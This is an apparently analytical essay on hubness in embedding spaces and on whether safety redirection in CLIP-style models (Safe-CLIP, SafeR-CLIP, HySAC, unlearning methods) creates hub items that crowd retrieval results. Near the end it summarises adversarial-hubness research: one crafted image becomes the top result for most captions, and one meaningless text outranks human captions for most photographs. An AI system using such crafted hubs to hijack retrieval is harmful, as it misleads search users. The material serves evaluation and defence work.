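Real collections have clusters, each with its own centre. Radovanović and colleagues divided 50 real data sets into clusters and found that, in most of them, an item's N₁₀ correlated more strongly with its distance from the nearest cluster mean than with its distance from the overall mean. In one set of handwritten digits, the correlations were −0.69 and −0.11. Hubness was also more closely related to a data set's intrinsic dimension than to the number of coordinates in its vectors. Intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of independent ways the items vary.

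Hara, Suzuki and colleagues (2015), in *Localized Centering*, showed that local hubs become important in large samples. They generated artificial documents as lists of word weights and compared a small collection in many dimensions with a larger one in fewer. They then moved the origin of each space to the overall mean, which makes every document equally similar to that mean and so removes any advantage from being near it.

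| | 2,000 documents, 4,000 dimensions | 10,000 documents, 500 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Skewness of N₁₀ | 4.45 | 5.88 |
| Skewness after moving the origin | 0.27 | 5.82 |
| Correlation of N₁₀ with similarity to the overall mean | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| Correlation of N₁₀ with similarity to the local mean | 0.76 | 0.77 |

Moving the origin removed nearly all the hubness in the small collection. It did almost nothing in the large one, because each hub there was central only within its own neighbourhood, close to its local mean (the average of its 20 nearest neighbours). Four real document collections followed the same pattern. Hubness increased as the samples grew from 100 to 4,000 documents, and moving the origin helped only in samples of fewer than about 500.

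In a larger collection, a query is more likely to have a document closer to it than the overall centre, but a small cluster has few documents that could be closer than the cluster's own centre. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, tested this with three text-embedding models and collections of 100 to 100,000 documents. They calculated how often the centre would be closer to a document than any other document was. The overall centre was often the closest point in small collections, but less often as they grew. In clusters of about 100 documents, the cluster's centre was the closest point in more than 74% of cases by cosine distance and more than 84% by straight-line distance, whatever the size of the collection. Results were similar for separate queries.

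Hardly any documents lay near these centres. So the most favourable positions for hubs are normally almost empty, and the hubs are the items that happen to lie a little closer to them than the rest. Redirection could place items in one of these positions.

Hubs can form near the overall mean even when the data has clusters. Suzuki and colleagues generated ten clusters of 100 vectors each in 300 dimensions. Vectors only slightly more similar to the overall mean than the others became hubs and appeared in the nearest-neighbour lists of vectors from other clusters, so only 22.7% of neighbours came from a vector's own cluster. Any two cluster means had a cosine of 0.97, which explains why so many neighbours came from other clusters. Embeddings that mostly point the same way can therefore have hubs near both the overall mean and the cluster means.

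### Fact or artifact?

Radovanović and colleagues described hubness as an inherent property of data distributions in high-dimensional space. In 2013, Low and colleagues asked whether it was fact or artifact, and argued that differences in density cause it. Salvy and colleagues explain that a point tends to find its nearest neighbours on the side where points are denser, so points closer to a density peak are chosen as neighbours more often. The edge of a distribution has the same effect even if the density inside is constant, because points near the edge can find neighbours only further in.

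In high dimensions, almost every point in a uniformly filled cube is near a face. The share of points within 5% of the cube's width from some face is 1 − 0.9^d in d dimensions, which is 19% in two dimensions and more than 99.99% in a hundred. The hubs in uniformly scattered data could therefore come from the cube having faces.

*Hubs and Hyperspheres* (Trosten, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) proved that a uniform distribution over a sphere's surface, which has no edge, has a mean of zero and no differences in density. Both explanations therefore predict no hubs in such a distribution, however many dimensions there are. The explanations are also closely related, because density rises toward the mean in data with a single peak. *Flattening the Density Gradient for Eliminating Spatial Centrality to Reduce Hubness* (Hara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2016) attributes the advantage of central points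 to differences in density. High dimension amplifies that advantage, but it arises only if the distribution is uneven. Neither explanation predicts that more data would remove it.

This matters for CLIP because cosine similarity ignores length, which in effect puts all embeddings on a sphere. For normally distributed data, that is almost enough to prevent hubs. In the highest-dimensional test in *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023), scaling such vectors to length one cut the skewness from 11.62 to 0.37. Real embeddings keep their hubs on the sphere because they cover it unevenly. Trosten and colleagues warn that spreading them out evenly would destroy the grouping by meaning that makes them useful. Redirection makes the coverage more uneven by moving inputs from one part of the sphere to another that is already occupied.

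### How a target becomes a local mean

Suppose redirection brings a group of unsafe queries close to one target. Their mean m then lies near the target. If all vectors have length one, the average cosine similarity between a gallery item g and the queries in the group is

‖m‖ · cos(g, m)

The length ‖m‖ is near 0 when the queries point in all directions and near 1 when they almost coincide. As the queries differ less, the items closest to m gain a larger average lead.

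For example, suppose two photographs have cosines of 0.30 and 0.25 with the direction of m and a cosine of 0.5 with each other. Suppose also that the remaining variation among the queries is normal and spread evenly over 100 dimensions. The first photograph then ranks higher than the second for 61% of the queries when ‖m‖ is 0.5. This share rises as the queries gather more tightly, reaching 94% when ‖m‖ is 0.95 and 100% when the queries coincide.

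With perfect redirection, an unsafe query has exactly the neighbour list of its target. For an image v, the count is then

N_k(v) = S_k(v) + Σₜ load(t) · [v is among the k nearest images to t]

where S_k(v) is the number of safe queries with v in their lists, the sum runs over all targets t, and the bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. A photograph can gain a high count from one heavily loaded target or from being close to many lightly loaded ones.

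The three cases below are inferences from this formula and the theory of hubs. Nobody has measured them on a redirected model. The first two assume 10,000 queries, of which 500 are unsafe, and a gallery of 10,000 images whose embeddings stay fixed. Each search returns ten images, so the average count is 10.

### Case A: a separate target for each query

If each of the 500 unsafe queries has its own target, every target has a load of one. At k = 1, if the image closest to each target is the photograph that belongs to it, 500 photographs gain one appearance each, so no hub forms.

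At k = 10, the remaining places go to the images that would fill the same positions in the lists of 500 ordinary safe queries. A photograph that already appears in 2% of such lists would appear in about ten of the 500. It was already a hub and remains one, but redirection has not made it more common across safe topics. Safe-CLIP should show this pattern if training reaches its targets, because Poppi and colleagues pair each unsafe caption with its own safe counterpart.

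If training is imperfect, an encoder might learn one general shift away from unsafe content without learning where each caption should go. The captions could then crowd into a region between their targets, even with 500 separate targets. A test would still have to measure where the queries land.

### Case B: one target for all unsafe queries

If all 500 unsafe queries land exactly on one shared target, they return the same ten images. Each of those images gains 500 appearances, compared with an average of 10.

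To calculate the new skewness, we can assume that the counts start with a standard deviation of 10 and a skewness of 2. The skewness is close to what Alomari and colleagues and *MINER* report for images in ordinary models, but the standard deviation is only an assumption. The starting variance is then 100, and the mean cubed deviation is 2 × 10³ = 2,000.

The 500 queries also leave their old lists, which costs the images 5,000 appearances, or 0.5 each on average. If every image loses the same amount, neither figure changes. Ten of 10,000 images are a share p = 0.001. If their earlier counts were typical, adding 500 to each increases the two figures by

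Variance: 500² · p(1 − p) = 249.75

Mean cubed deviation: 500³ · p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) ≈ 124,625

The skewness is therefore

S = (2,000 + 124,625) / (100 + 249.75)^1.5 ≈ 126,625 / 6,541 ≈ 19.4

If images lose appearances in proportion to their earlier counts, the skewness is 20.2. Either way, it rises about tenfold. The Robin Hood index can rise by at most 0.05, because only 5,000 of the 100,000 list places have moved.

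The effect depends strongly on how tightly the queries cluster. If there are several targets, or if training leaves the queries scattered around one target, more images share the 5,000 places. The next table repeats the calculation for different numbers of images, assuming they share the places equally.

| Images that share the 5,000 places | Appearances each gains | Skewness afterwards |
|---|---|---|
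| 10 | 500 | 19.4 |
| 20 | 250 | 9.8 |
| 50 | 100 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 1.9 |

Splitting the unsafe queries equally between two targets with separate neighbours would halve the skewness, and splitting them among ten would nearly hide the effect. With ten targets, 100 images would still each have about six times the average count, almost all of it from unsafe queries. Counting unsafe queries separately would reveal this concentration even when the overall skewness did not.

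In this case, the safe queries return the same results as before, because a result depends only on the query and the gallery, and neither has changed for them. Skewness can therefore rise from 2 to 19 without affecting harmless searches. The 500 different unsafe queries now all return the same ten pictures. That would be acceptable to a designer who wants a fixed safe response, but not to one who wants a relevant safe alternative.

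Retraining the text encoder may also move safe queries. A caption about a kitchen knife could be moved to the target along with captions about stabbings, and return the same ten pictures. This would harm ordinary search, and the extent would depend on how well training keeps safe captions in place.

### Case C: unsafe images at one point

Redirection can also move the stored images. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 images are unsafe and all collapse onto one point. To simplify the arithmetic, let all 10,000 queries now be safe.

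If the shared target is closer to a safe query than any other image is, the collapsed images fill all ten places in the list. If three other images are closer, the collapsed images take the remaining seven places, and if ten or more are closer, the collapsed images take none. An ordinary hub does different damage because it is a single image and can take only one place in each list.

The usual counts could miss the collapse completely. Suppose the shared point is the closest one to 500 safe queries and too far away to appear in any other query's results. The collapsed images then fill all 5,000 places in those queries' result lists, so 5% of all searches return only redirected images. But if the search program breaks ties at random, each of the 500 images appears about ten times, which is average for the gallery. The standard deviation of their counts would be only about 3, less than the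 10 assumed for ordinary images, so the collapse could even make the gallery look less hub-prone.

If the program breaks ties by storage order instead, the same ten images appear in all 500 lists, and the skewness jumps as it does when unsafe queries share a target. The measured hubness would then depend on how the software breaks ties.

One remedy is to group images whose embeddings nearly coincide and count each group once per list. Before redirection, nearly every image is its own group. Afterwards, the collapsed group counts as one item that appears in 500 lists, against an average of about 10, so it is clearly a hub. Counting the lists that a single group fills completely is also useful, because users see this directly.

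A shared target also becomes harder to retrieve. If the 500 unsafe images land on the position of a safe photograph, a query for that photograph returns 501 images tied for first place. With random tie-breaking, the correct image has a 2% chance of appearing in the top ten. Separate targets would avoid such a large tie, though each safe photograph with an unsafe twin would still share its position with that twin.

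### Central and generic targets

Collapsed images damage more searches when they sit at the centre of a cluster, because the centre is the closest point to most of the cluster's queries. A photograph at the edge of a small cluster is closest to only a few. If the figures from Li and colleagues carried over, the centre of an average cluster with 100 queries would be the closest point, by cosine, to more than 74 of them. Ten redirected images at that centre would fill the first ten results for all of those queries.

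A target at the overall centre would affect queries on every subject in a small gallery, but more images would outrank it as the gallery grew. The worst target for a large gallery may therefore be the middle of a popular subject. An average of many safe captions or a vague phrase such as "a photo" could land there, though this would need checking for each model.

Li and colleagues also found that, for three text-embedding models, the cosine similarity between a document and the overall centre exceeded the average similarity between documents by 0.23 or 0.24. For vectors of length one with mean c, the average gap is ‖c‖(1 − ‖c‖), which cannot exceed 0.25, so the gaps they measured were close to the maximum.

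Those results concern texts compared with texts. CLIP adds another risk because it places images and captions in separate regions, with a typical cosine of only about 0.31 between a photograph and its own caption. If training moved an unsafe image all the way to a safe caption, the image would lie among the texts and be more similar than a typical correct photograph to every query whose cosine with that caption was above 0.31. Many unrelated queries might exceed that threshold, so the image could become a hub even if no other image shared its target. Safe-CLIP and SafeR-CLIP draw unsafe images toward both safe captions and safe photographs, and the pull toward photographs should keep the images from moving all the way into the text region.

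A central target does less harm if only the queries move, because safe queries then keep their results wherever the target is. However, the ten images closest to a generic text target are likely to be hubs already, so a photograph with 200 appearances could rise to 700. A less central target would instead raise an ordinary photograph from 10 to 510.

### Hubs that the target rule inherits

SafeR-CLIP redirects each unsafe caption to its nearest safe caption. A safe caption's target load, the number of unsafe captions redirected to it, therefore equals its N₁ with the unsafe captions as queries. As a result, safe captions that are already hubs become targets for many unsafe captions.

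According to the theory, the hubs would be the safe captions closest to the centre of a group of unsafe ones, such as a plain description of people in a street that resembles many different scenes of street violence. The rule keeps each move short, as it was meant to, but a caption that is close to many unsafe captions is a hub.

Chance alone would produce some inequality. With about 159,000 training captions and an average load of one unsafe caption per safe caption, the most heavily loaded safe caption would have about eight by chance. Loads of 50 or more would clearly indicate hubs.

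Such loads are less likely because each rewritten caption's safe original is among the candidates. If the rewriting changed only a few words, the original would usually be the nearest and most loads would stay close to one. But Yousaf and colleagues measured an average similarity of only 0.62 between paired captions in ViSU, compared with 0.81 in NSFWCaps, a smaller test set they built with more careful rewriting. The less similar the paired captions are, the more often some other caption is the nearest, so hubs are more likely to become targets in ViSU than in a training set built like NSFWCaps.

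Training would also make an inherited hub more harmful for search. Before redirection, 50 unsafe captions may share a nearest safe caption but still lie at 50 different positions, each with different photographs nearby. Perfect redirection moves all 50 to the same position, so they return the same ten photographs, and each of those photographs gains 50 appearances. A photograph close to several such targets gains appearances from all of them. Ten targets with an average load of six would give it 60 appearances, compared with ten if each target had a load of one.

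## What experiments on redirected models show

No published study appears to count hubs before and after redirection. The researchers who built redirected models instead tested how often a search finds the right item, how often it returns something unsafe, and how accurately the model labels ordinary photographs. Yousaf and colleagues also measured how far training moved the model's weights, but they did not count k-occurrences. These results still limit how large some hubs could be, and they show how much of the lost accuracy could have causes other than hubs.

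### The accuracy that redirection costs

Yousaf and colleagues compared four versions of one CLIP model: the original, SafeR-CLIP, a Safe-CLIP that they retrained with the same settings, and a version fine-tuned on the safe items in ViSU with only the preservation losses, so that its training redirects nothing. They averaged zero-shot accuracy over 11 data sets, including ImageNet, four variants of it, and collections of pets, flowers and cars.

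The search tests measure recall at rank 1, the percentage of queries whose correct item comes first. The correct item for a safe caption is its own photograph, and for an unsafe caption it is the photograph of the paired safe caption. The ViSU test set has 5,000 pairs of safe and unsafe captions, and NSFWCaps has 1,000.

| Model | Zero-shot accuracy | Safe captions, NSFWCaps | Unsafe captions, NSFWCaps | Safe captions, ViSU | Unsafe captions, ViSU |
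|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 74.3 | 69.6 | 3.8 | 36.8 | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuned on safe data only | 67.3 | 78.9 | 4.6 | 54.5 | 2.0 |
| Safe-CLIP | 52.2 | 76.6 | 35.4 | 49.1 | 14.5 |
| SafeR-CLIP | 60.2 | 81.8 | 79.5 | 52.0 | 27.9 |

Safe-CLIP's accuracy is 22.1 points below the original model's. The model fine-tuned on safe data is 7.0 points below, so about a third of Safe-CLIP's loss also appears without any redirection. Subtracting those 7.0 points leaves 15.1 unexplained for Safe-CLIP and 7.1 for SafeR-CLIP. These figures are approximate because the safe-only model had an easier task, and training it on any second task might have lowered its accuracy by more than 7 points. Each model also comes from a single training run, so small differences could be due to chance.

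The pattern is similar in SigLIP, another image–text model. Its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 71.3% with Safe-CLIP's method and to 76.6% with SafeR-CLIP's. However, that test had no safe-only version for comparison.

The photographs and class names in these accuracy tests are mostly harmless, so redirection that moved only unsafe inputs would leave accuracy unchanged. The 15-point drop therefore comes from side effects on harmless images, class prototypes or both. Hubs could contribute to the drop only if those side effects bring many images closer to the same few prototypes.

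Redirection did much less damage to harmless searches. On NSFWCaps, both redirected models found the right photograph more often than the original CLIP. Compared with the safe-only model, Safe-CLIP lost 2.3 points and SafeR-CLIP gained 2.9. Safe-CLIP matched 766 of 1,000 safe captions with 766 different photographs, so no single photograph can have been returned for most of the captions in this test. NSFWCaps shows many objects that are rare in COCO, but its captions are full sentences like those in the training data. The short prompts and fine categories of the classification tests differ more from what the preservation losses protect.

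### How far recall limits a hub

Recall at rank 1 limits the size of a hub because each query has its own correct photograph. On NSFWCaps, SafeR-CLIP ranked the correct photograph first for 795 unsafe captions, each with a different photograph, so the captions had not all collapsed onto one point. At most, the other 205 captions can all share one wrong first result, which gives that image an N₁ of 205, or 206 if it is also the correct answer to one of the 795.

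| Model and test | Unsafe captions | Reach their own safe photograph | Reach something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeR-CLIP, NSFWCaps | 1,000 | 795 | 205 |
| Safe-CLIP, NSFWCaps | 1,000 | 354 | 646 |
| SafeR-CLIP, ViSU | 5,000 | 1,395 | 3,605 |
| Safe-CLIP, ViSU | 5,000 | 725 | 4,275 |

The results in every row rule out complete collapse but not a large hub. According to the appendix by Yousaf and colleagues, the gallery for unsafe queries mixes safe and unsafe images, with about 2,000 images for NSFWCaps and 10,000 for ViSU. If appearances were spread evenly, each image would average half an appearance, so an image with 206 appearances would be an extreme hub. SafeR-CLIP's lower recall on ViSU is not evidence of more crowding, because ViSU has a larger gallery and less closely matched pairs.

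With a mixed gallery, a caption that fails to retrieve its safe photograph may have retrieved its own unsafe image instead. That is a safety failure, but it does not create a hub, because each caption has a different unsafe image. In their study of HySAC, Poppi and colleagues ran the ViSU test twice with the same queries and gallery, counting the safe counterpart as correct the first time and the unsafe one the second. The sum of the two recalls is the share of queries that retrieved either counterpart, and the rest must have retrieved an item from another pair. The Safe-CLIP figures here are for the original version, which retrieved the safe photograph less often than the retrained one.

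| First result (% of unsafe queries) | Captions, CLIP | Captions, Safe-CLIP | Images, CLIP | Images, Safe-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own safe counterpart | 2.0 | 8.0 | 4.6 | 19.1 |
| Own unsafe counterpart | 68.4 | 47.7 | 67.1 | 32.1 |
| Item from another pair | 29.6 | 44.3 | 28.3 | 48.8 |

With Safe-CLIP, the share of captions that return their own unsafe image falls by about 21 percentage points. The share that return the safe counterpart rises by only 6 points, while the share that return an item from another pair rises by about 15, or 735 additional captions in a test with 5,000. Those 735 captions could all have the same first result, which would be a severe hub, or they could have hundreds of different ones. A caption about a street fight, for example, might return any of several ordinary street scenes. The published figures do not show whether these results include a new hub.

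Recall in the top ten does not limit hubs in the same way, since one image could appear in every list without displacing the correct one, but it does limit antihubs. Safe-CLIP placed the safe counterpart in the top ten for 46.9% of captions and the unsafe counterpart for 80.0%. At least 6,345 of the 10,000 images therefore appeared in at least one list, so at most 37% were antihubs. The same calculation gives at most 41% for the original CLIP. Because both figures are upper limits, the true share could have risen or fallen.

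*Safe Vision-Language Models via Unsafe Weights Manipulation* (D'Incà, Peruzzo and colleagues) criticises recall as a measure of safety, because a model that always returned a safe but wrong item would score zero. That objection is fair, but recall is useful for studying hubs because it depends on which item the model returns. The paper instead compares each query with only two candidates, its safe and its unsafe counterpart, and this comparison cannot detect a hub.

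The comparison does show that redirected images have not completely merged with their targets. If they had, about half of the unsafe captions would be more similar to the safe photograph than to the unsafe one with Safe-CLIP, but only 19.0% were. For safe captions, the share was 50.1%, which is about chance, compared with 73.1% with the original CLIP. D’Incà and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning made the model lose useful knowledge. Redirection itself could also be responsible for the drop, because it moves each unsafe image toward its safe counterpart and makes the two harder to tell apart.

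Tests with real unsafe photographs provide less evidence about hubs. Poppi and colleagues mixed 1,000 such photographs from each of three sources with 10,000 safe images, and searched them with 5,000 unsafe captions. For one source, a collection of nude images, the share of safe results was 78.2% with CLIP, 92.6% with Safe-CLIP and 96.2% with HySAC. A model that returned the same safe image for every query would score 100%. The researchers could not check whether the safe results were relevant, because no data set pairs real unsafe images with suitable safe alternatives.

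### Moving queries toward the centre

Many unsafe queries can still be told apart after HySAC moves them toward the centre of its space. In the ViSU test, 30.5% of unsafe captions and 42.1% of unsafe images retrieved their own safe counterparts as the first result, compared with 8.0% and 19.1% for Safe-CLIP. At least 1,525 of the 5,000 captions therefore had first results that differed from one another. The first results for the other 3,475 are unknown, and they can't be inferred from the unsafe-retrieval test because HySAC moves the queries differently in that test.

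Poppi and colleagues also tested which losses matter. When they removed the loss that places unsafe captions inside the cones of safe photographs, the search retrieved safe counterparts for only 1.4% of unsafe captions, while recall for safe captions rose slightly, from 49.8% to 51.0%. Separating safe from unsafe content thus made redirection work with only a small drop in ordinary recall, and it did not require sending every query to the same destination.

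The study comes close to testing one cause of hubs directly. It plots how far the ViSU training items lie from the centre of each model's space, using the average direction of all embeddings as the centre for CLIP and Safe-CLIP. HySAC separates safe from unsafe items by this distance, but Safe-CLIP does not, so there is no sign that Safe-CLIP moved unsafe content as a whole toward the overall centre. Items could still have gathered around local centres, which matter more in large galleries.

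### Where forgotten classes go

Methods that make a model forget a class show prediction hubs more directly, because images of that class must receive some other label. Kunananthaseelan and colleagues report that, in tests with flowers, pets and cars, DIET reduced average accuracy on forgotten classes to 8.06% and scored 69.04% on what the model should retain. About 92% of images from forgotten classes received a wrong label, but accuracy doesn't show whether they all received the same one or were spread over dozens.

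DIET's test without optimal transport does not measure the effect of sharing a target. To measure it, the researchers would have to compare several targets with a single target at a similar distance.

Pujol Vidal and colleagues tested Alignment Calibration in CLIP and in MERU, a similar model that uses hyperbolic space. They made both models forget dogs, then evaluated them on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and on Oxford Pets. The table shows the percentage of images the models labeled correctly.

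| Model | Other classes, CIFAR-10 | Dogs, CIFAR-10 | Cats, Pets | Dogs, Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, original | 59.4 | 66.4 | 74.6 | 73.2 |
| CLIP, after forgetting | 58.7 | 21.2 | 74.9 | 31.5 |
| MERU, original | 38.1 | 94.6 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| MERU, after forgetting | 54.0 | 0.0 | 66.3 | 10.8 |

The confusion matrices in the supplement show how many images of each CIFAR-10 class receive each label. Pujol Vidal and colleagues report that CLIP still recognises some dogs and labels most of the others "cat". MERU mislabels practically all dogs, mostly as "cat" and otherwise mainly as "horse". The standard CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 images per class, so more than 500 dogs would add to MERU's "cat" count. This is a substantial concentration, since an even spread would give each label 1,000 predictions in total.

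The accuracy table does not show that concentration. Labelling a dog as a cat lowers the accuracy for dogs but does not affect the accuracy for cats, which is measured only on images of cats. A user who searched for everything labelled "cat" would find the mislabelled dog among the results.

This is still weak evidence that redirection itself creates a prediction hub. Alignment Calibration does not use cats as a target. Cats are the most similar class left, and the original model might choose them just as often if someone removed "dog" from its labels. The method can also weaken an existing concentration of predictions. Before forgetting, MERU labelled 94.6% of dogs correctly but only 38.1% of the other images, and its errors included horses labelled as dogs. After forgetting, accuracy on the other classes rose to 54.0%. Forgetting may not have caused this rise, since ordinary fine-tuning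 on the full training data raised accuracy to 56.4%.

The losses in Alignment Calibration could draw all dog images toward one place. To test whether the images could still be told apart, Pujol Vidal and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the image embeddings. After forgetting was applied to CLIP, the classifier still identified the correct breed for 87.5% of the dogs in Oxford Pets, compared with 31.5% for zero-shot classification, so the images had not collapsed onto one point. They might still have moved closer together, because a trained classifier can use differences too small to matter in a search.

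The optional loss that draws forgotten images and captions toward the origin is the closest these studies come to varying the pull of one shared target. Pujol Vidal and colleagues tried four weights in MERU:

| Weight of the pull | Other classes, CIFAR-10 | Dogs, CIFAR-10 | Cats, Pets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.0% | 13.0% | 46.3% |
| 0.1 | 52.7% | 0.0% | 67.9% |
| 0.5 | 54.0% | 0.0% | 66.3% |
| 2.0 | 56.8% | 49.2% | 74.8% |

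A stronger pull did not reduce accuracy on the retained classes. A reduction would be expected if the central "dog" prototype were attracting their images. At the highest weight, however, the model recognised almost half the dogs again, so accuracy on the retained classes may have recovered because it forgot less. The researchers ran each condition only once and did not report how close the embeddings came to the origin.

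### Other explanations for the lost accuracy

Yousaf and colleagues changed Safe-CLIP into SafeR-CLIP in three steps and measured the result after each one. Their figures for zero-shot accuracy and for recall at rank 1 on ViSU help to compare the possible causes:

| Version | Zero-shot accuracy | Unsafe captions to safe photographs | Unsafe images to safe captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-CLIP | 52.2% | 14.5% | 23.8% |
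| With the relative loss | 56.4% | 28.0% | 22.1% |
| With the nearest safe caption as target | 58.6% | 27.9% | 25.0% |
| With easier pairs first | 60.2% | 27.9% | 24.6% |

The first step replaces Safe-CLIP's contrastive loss, which pushes unsafe captions away from suitable photographs (false negatives). This recovered 4.2 of the 15.1 missing points. The new loss also pushes each unsafe input away from its original counterpart, so removing false negatives may not account for the entire gain.

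Mismatched pairs seem to matter less. Choosing the nearest safe caption recovered another 2.2 points. In the original Safe-CLIP study, Poppi and colleagues asked 20 people to assess 1,000 examples from ViSU, and the raters judged 82.8% of the safe and unsafe captions to be coherent in meaning. Most pairs are therefore usable, but bad ones are common enough to interfere with training. Starting with easier pairs recovered 1.6 points more, which leaves 7.1 points unrecovered after all three steps. The order of the steps could affect how much each one appears to contribute.

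Accuracy rose after each of the first two steps, even though these are the steps most likely to increase crowding. The share of unsafe captions matched to their own safe photographs nearly doubled after the first step and hardly changed after the second. That share should have fallen if the nearest-caption rule had sent most captions to a few photographs. Heavy crowding therefore seems unlikely to be the main cause of Safe-CLIP's losses, though a smaller group of captions could still share a hub.

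One variant does show a pattern that crowding could produce. Yousaf and colleagues replaced the nearest safe item with the average of the two or three nearest, which places the target closer to a local centre. The share of unsafe images matched to their own safe captions fell from 24.6% to 21.6% with two items and 19.4% with three. Accuracy changed little, at 59.6% and 59.9%. The researchers attribute the drop to less precise matches, which is just as plausible as crowding, because an averaged target could match each image to a different wrong caption.

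General forgetting has the strongest support. The safe-only model lost 7 points without redirection, and SafeR-CLIP, which lost less than Safe-CLIP, also stayed closer to the original weights. D'Incà and colleagues' method, Unsafe Weights Manipulation, provides further evidence. It needs no training and has no safe target. It compares how strongly each weight responds to unsafe and safe examples, then reverses the sign of the weights most associated with unsafe content.

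Average accuracy on 17 data sets was 72.7% for CLIP, 61.3% after this change and 54.2% for Safe-CLIP. D'Incà and colleagues also tried two simpler methods that prune weights linked to unsafe content, which reduced accuracy to 56.3% and 43.3%. A model can therefore lose as much accuracy as Safe-CLIP did without redirecting anything to a target.

The two methods also tend to lose more points on the same data sets. Safe-CLIP lost 32.0 points on car models and 28.6 on flowers, but only 6.4 on CIFAR-10. Unsafe Weights Manipulation lost 22.2, 27.0 and 4.1 points on the same three. Across all 17 data sets, the rank correlation between the two sets of losses is about 0.67. Fine distinctions seem easy to damage, whether or not a method redirects concepts to a target. But on ImageNet-A, a collection of unusually difficult photographs, Safe-CLIP lost 34.2 points and Unsafe Weights Manipulation only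 11.4, so redirection may cause some additional damage.

False negatives, mismatched pairs and forgetting are reasons why embeddings end up in the wrong places, and hubs are one pattern they can form there, so hubs are not simply a competing explanation. A model that labels 52% of 50,000 photographs correctly makes 24,000 errors, and its accuracy is the same whether those errors all fall on one class or are spread over a thousand.

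## What hubs do to text-image search

Ordinary hubs reduce search accuracy by a few percentage points, while a single item placed close to everything can be the first result for most queries. The effect of a redirected image could be anywhere between these extremes, depending on its position in the embedding space.

### Ordinary hubs

Many of the published counts come from text-to-video search, which works like text-to-image search but with videos in the gallery. *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation* plots how often captions retrieved each video for four models on MSR-VTT, a standard collection of 10,000 short videos, and for one of those models on four other collections. In every chart, a few videos come up extremely often and others never do, even with CLIP2Video, the most accurate of the four models. At k = 10, the skewness was 0.56 on COCO, 0.94 on MSR-VTT and 1.21 on DiDeMo,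 another video collection. DiDeMo's test has one description per video, so chance alone would produce a skewness of about 0.32.

Lin and colleagues report much stronger hubness for six newer models on MSR-VTT. Skewness ranges from 4.67 to 7.37, the Robin Hood index from 0.64 to 0.90, and the antihub share from 34% to 78%. They do not give k for these figures, so the two sets of skewness values are not comparable.

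Some of the antihub shares also conflict with the recall figures in the same paper. The HBI model ranked the correct video first for 48.6% of captions. The test has 1,000 videos with one caption each, so at least 486 videos appeared in a list. At most 51.4% can therefore be antihubs, but the paper reports 55%. Some of the hubness figures must come from a different test or a different copy of the model, or contain an error. The figures are evidence that hubs are common in these models, but the exact percentages are unreliable.

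Lin and colleagues tested whether some photographs come up often in CLIP searches because they suit many queries. They counted how often each photograph appeared among the 15 nearest neighbours of captions, and treated a photograph as relevant if its own caption resembled the query. Relevant photographs mostly had low counts, and the photographs with the highest counts did not fit the queries. However, they measured resemblance with CLIP's own text encoder, so the test of relevance was not independent of the model.

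Ordinary hubs seem to lower recall by roughly three to five percentage points, judging from two attempts to reduce them. In *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation*, one correction raised CLIP's recall at rank 1 on COCO from 30.3% to 34.8%. Lin and colleagues trained a model to avoid hubs, which lowered the skewness from 5.97 to 3.20 and raised recall on MSR-VTT from 46.8% to 49.5%. Some hubs remained in both cases, and either method may have helped for other reasons.

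### One image in 21,000 searches

Zhang, Fnu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, tested how much damage a hub can do. They made one image that lay close to as many captions as possible, added it to a gallery of 5,000 COCO photographs, and searched the gallery with 25,000 captions. In ImageBind, a model that embeds images, text and sound in one space, the added image was the top result for 21,136 captions. The ordinary photograph that came first most often did so for 102 captions, which was still about 20 times the average of five.

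Nothing else in the gallery changed, so the added image caused the loss of accuracy. The table gives averages over 100 such images, each tested separately. OpenCLIP is an open reimplementation of CLIP.

| Model | Correct photograph first, before and after | Correct photograph in top ten, before and after | Added image first |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 48.4% → 10.9% | 81.0% → 79.8% | 85.1% |
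| AudioCLIP | 18.8% → 8.8% | 50.7% → 49.3% | 62.0% |
| OpenCLIP, ViT version | 48.5% → 11.3% | 81.1% → 79.9% | 84.4% |
| OpenCLIP, ResNet-50 version | 28.3% → 1.4% | 64.1% → 62.2% | 97.6% |

Top-ten recall hardly falls because a single hub image takes only one place in each list and moves the correct photograph down by one. Someone who looks through a page of results is almost as likely to find it as before, but a program that uses only the first result fails most of the time.

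The added image ranks first so often because the correct photograph is not very similar to its caption. In ImageBind, the average cosine between a photograph and its own caption is 0.311, while the average between the centre of all the captions and an individual caption is 0.454. A point at that centre is therefore closer to a typical caption than the caption's own photograph is. The added images did not quite reach the centre, but their average cosine with the captions was still 0.392.

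The captions do not have to be very similar for this to happen. If they all have length one and their mean is c, then

average cosine between a caption and the centre = ‖c‖

average cosine between two captions ≈ ‖c‖²

Zhang and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.219 between a random caption and the others. The square root of 0.219 is 0.47, close to the average cosine of 0.454 they found between the captions and their centre. A weak direction shared by all the captions is enough to create a point fairly close to every one of them. Ordinary photographs do not lie there, and the average cosine between a random photograph and the captions was only 0.014.

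### One text for every photograph

In *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP*, Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2026) studied the opposite direction, in which photographs are the queries and captions are the gallery. For each of ten CLIP-style models, they found a single text, usually a meaningless string, that scores highly against unrelated photographs. In a standard version of CLIP, this text scored higher than a human-written caption for 78.6% of COCO photographs. Its average cosine similarity with the photographs was about 0.34, against 0.30 for the human captions. Across the ten models, the text scored higher than the human caption for 52% to 90% of COCO photographs. On nocaps, a collection with many objects that COCO's captions do not cover, the range was 35% to 71%.

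The strings harmed search less than these percentages suggest. In standard CLIP, the share of photographs with a correct caption in first place fell from 50.5% to 44.2%. Each photograph has five correct captions in a gallery of 25,000. A string can be closer to the photograph than a typical correct caption and still not come first, because it also has to beat the best of the other captions. A redirected image would face the same obstacle.

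Of the five models that Deguchi and colleagues tested in search, Apple's DFN5B-CLIP was the most accurate on COCO, but it also lost the most accuracy. Its share of correct first results fell from 70.4% to 41.1%.

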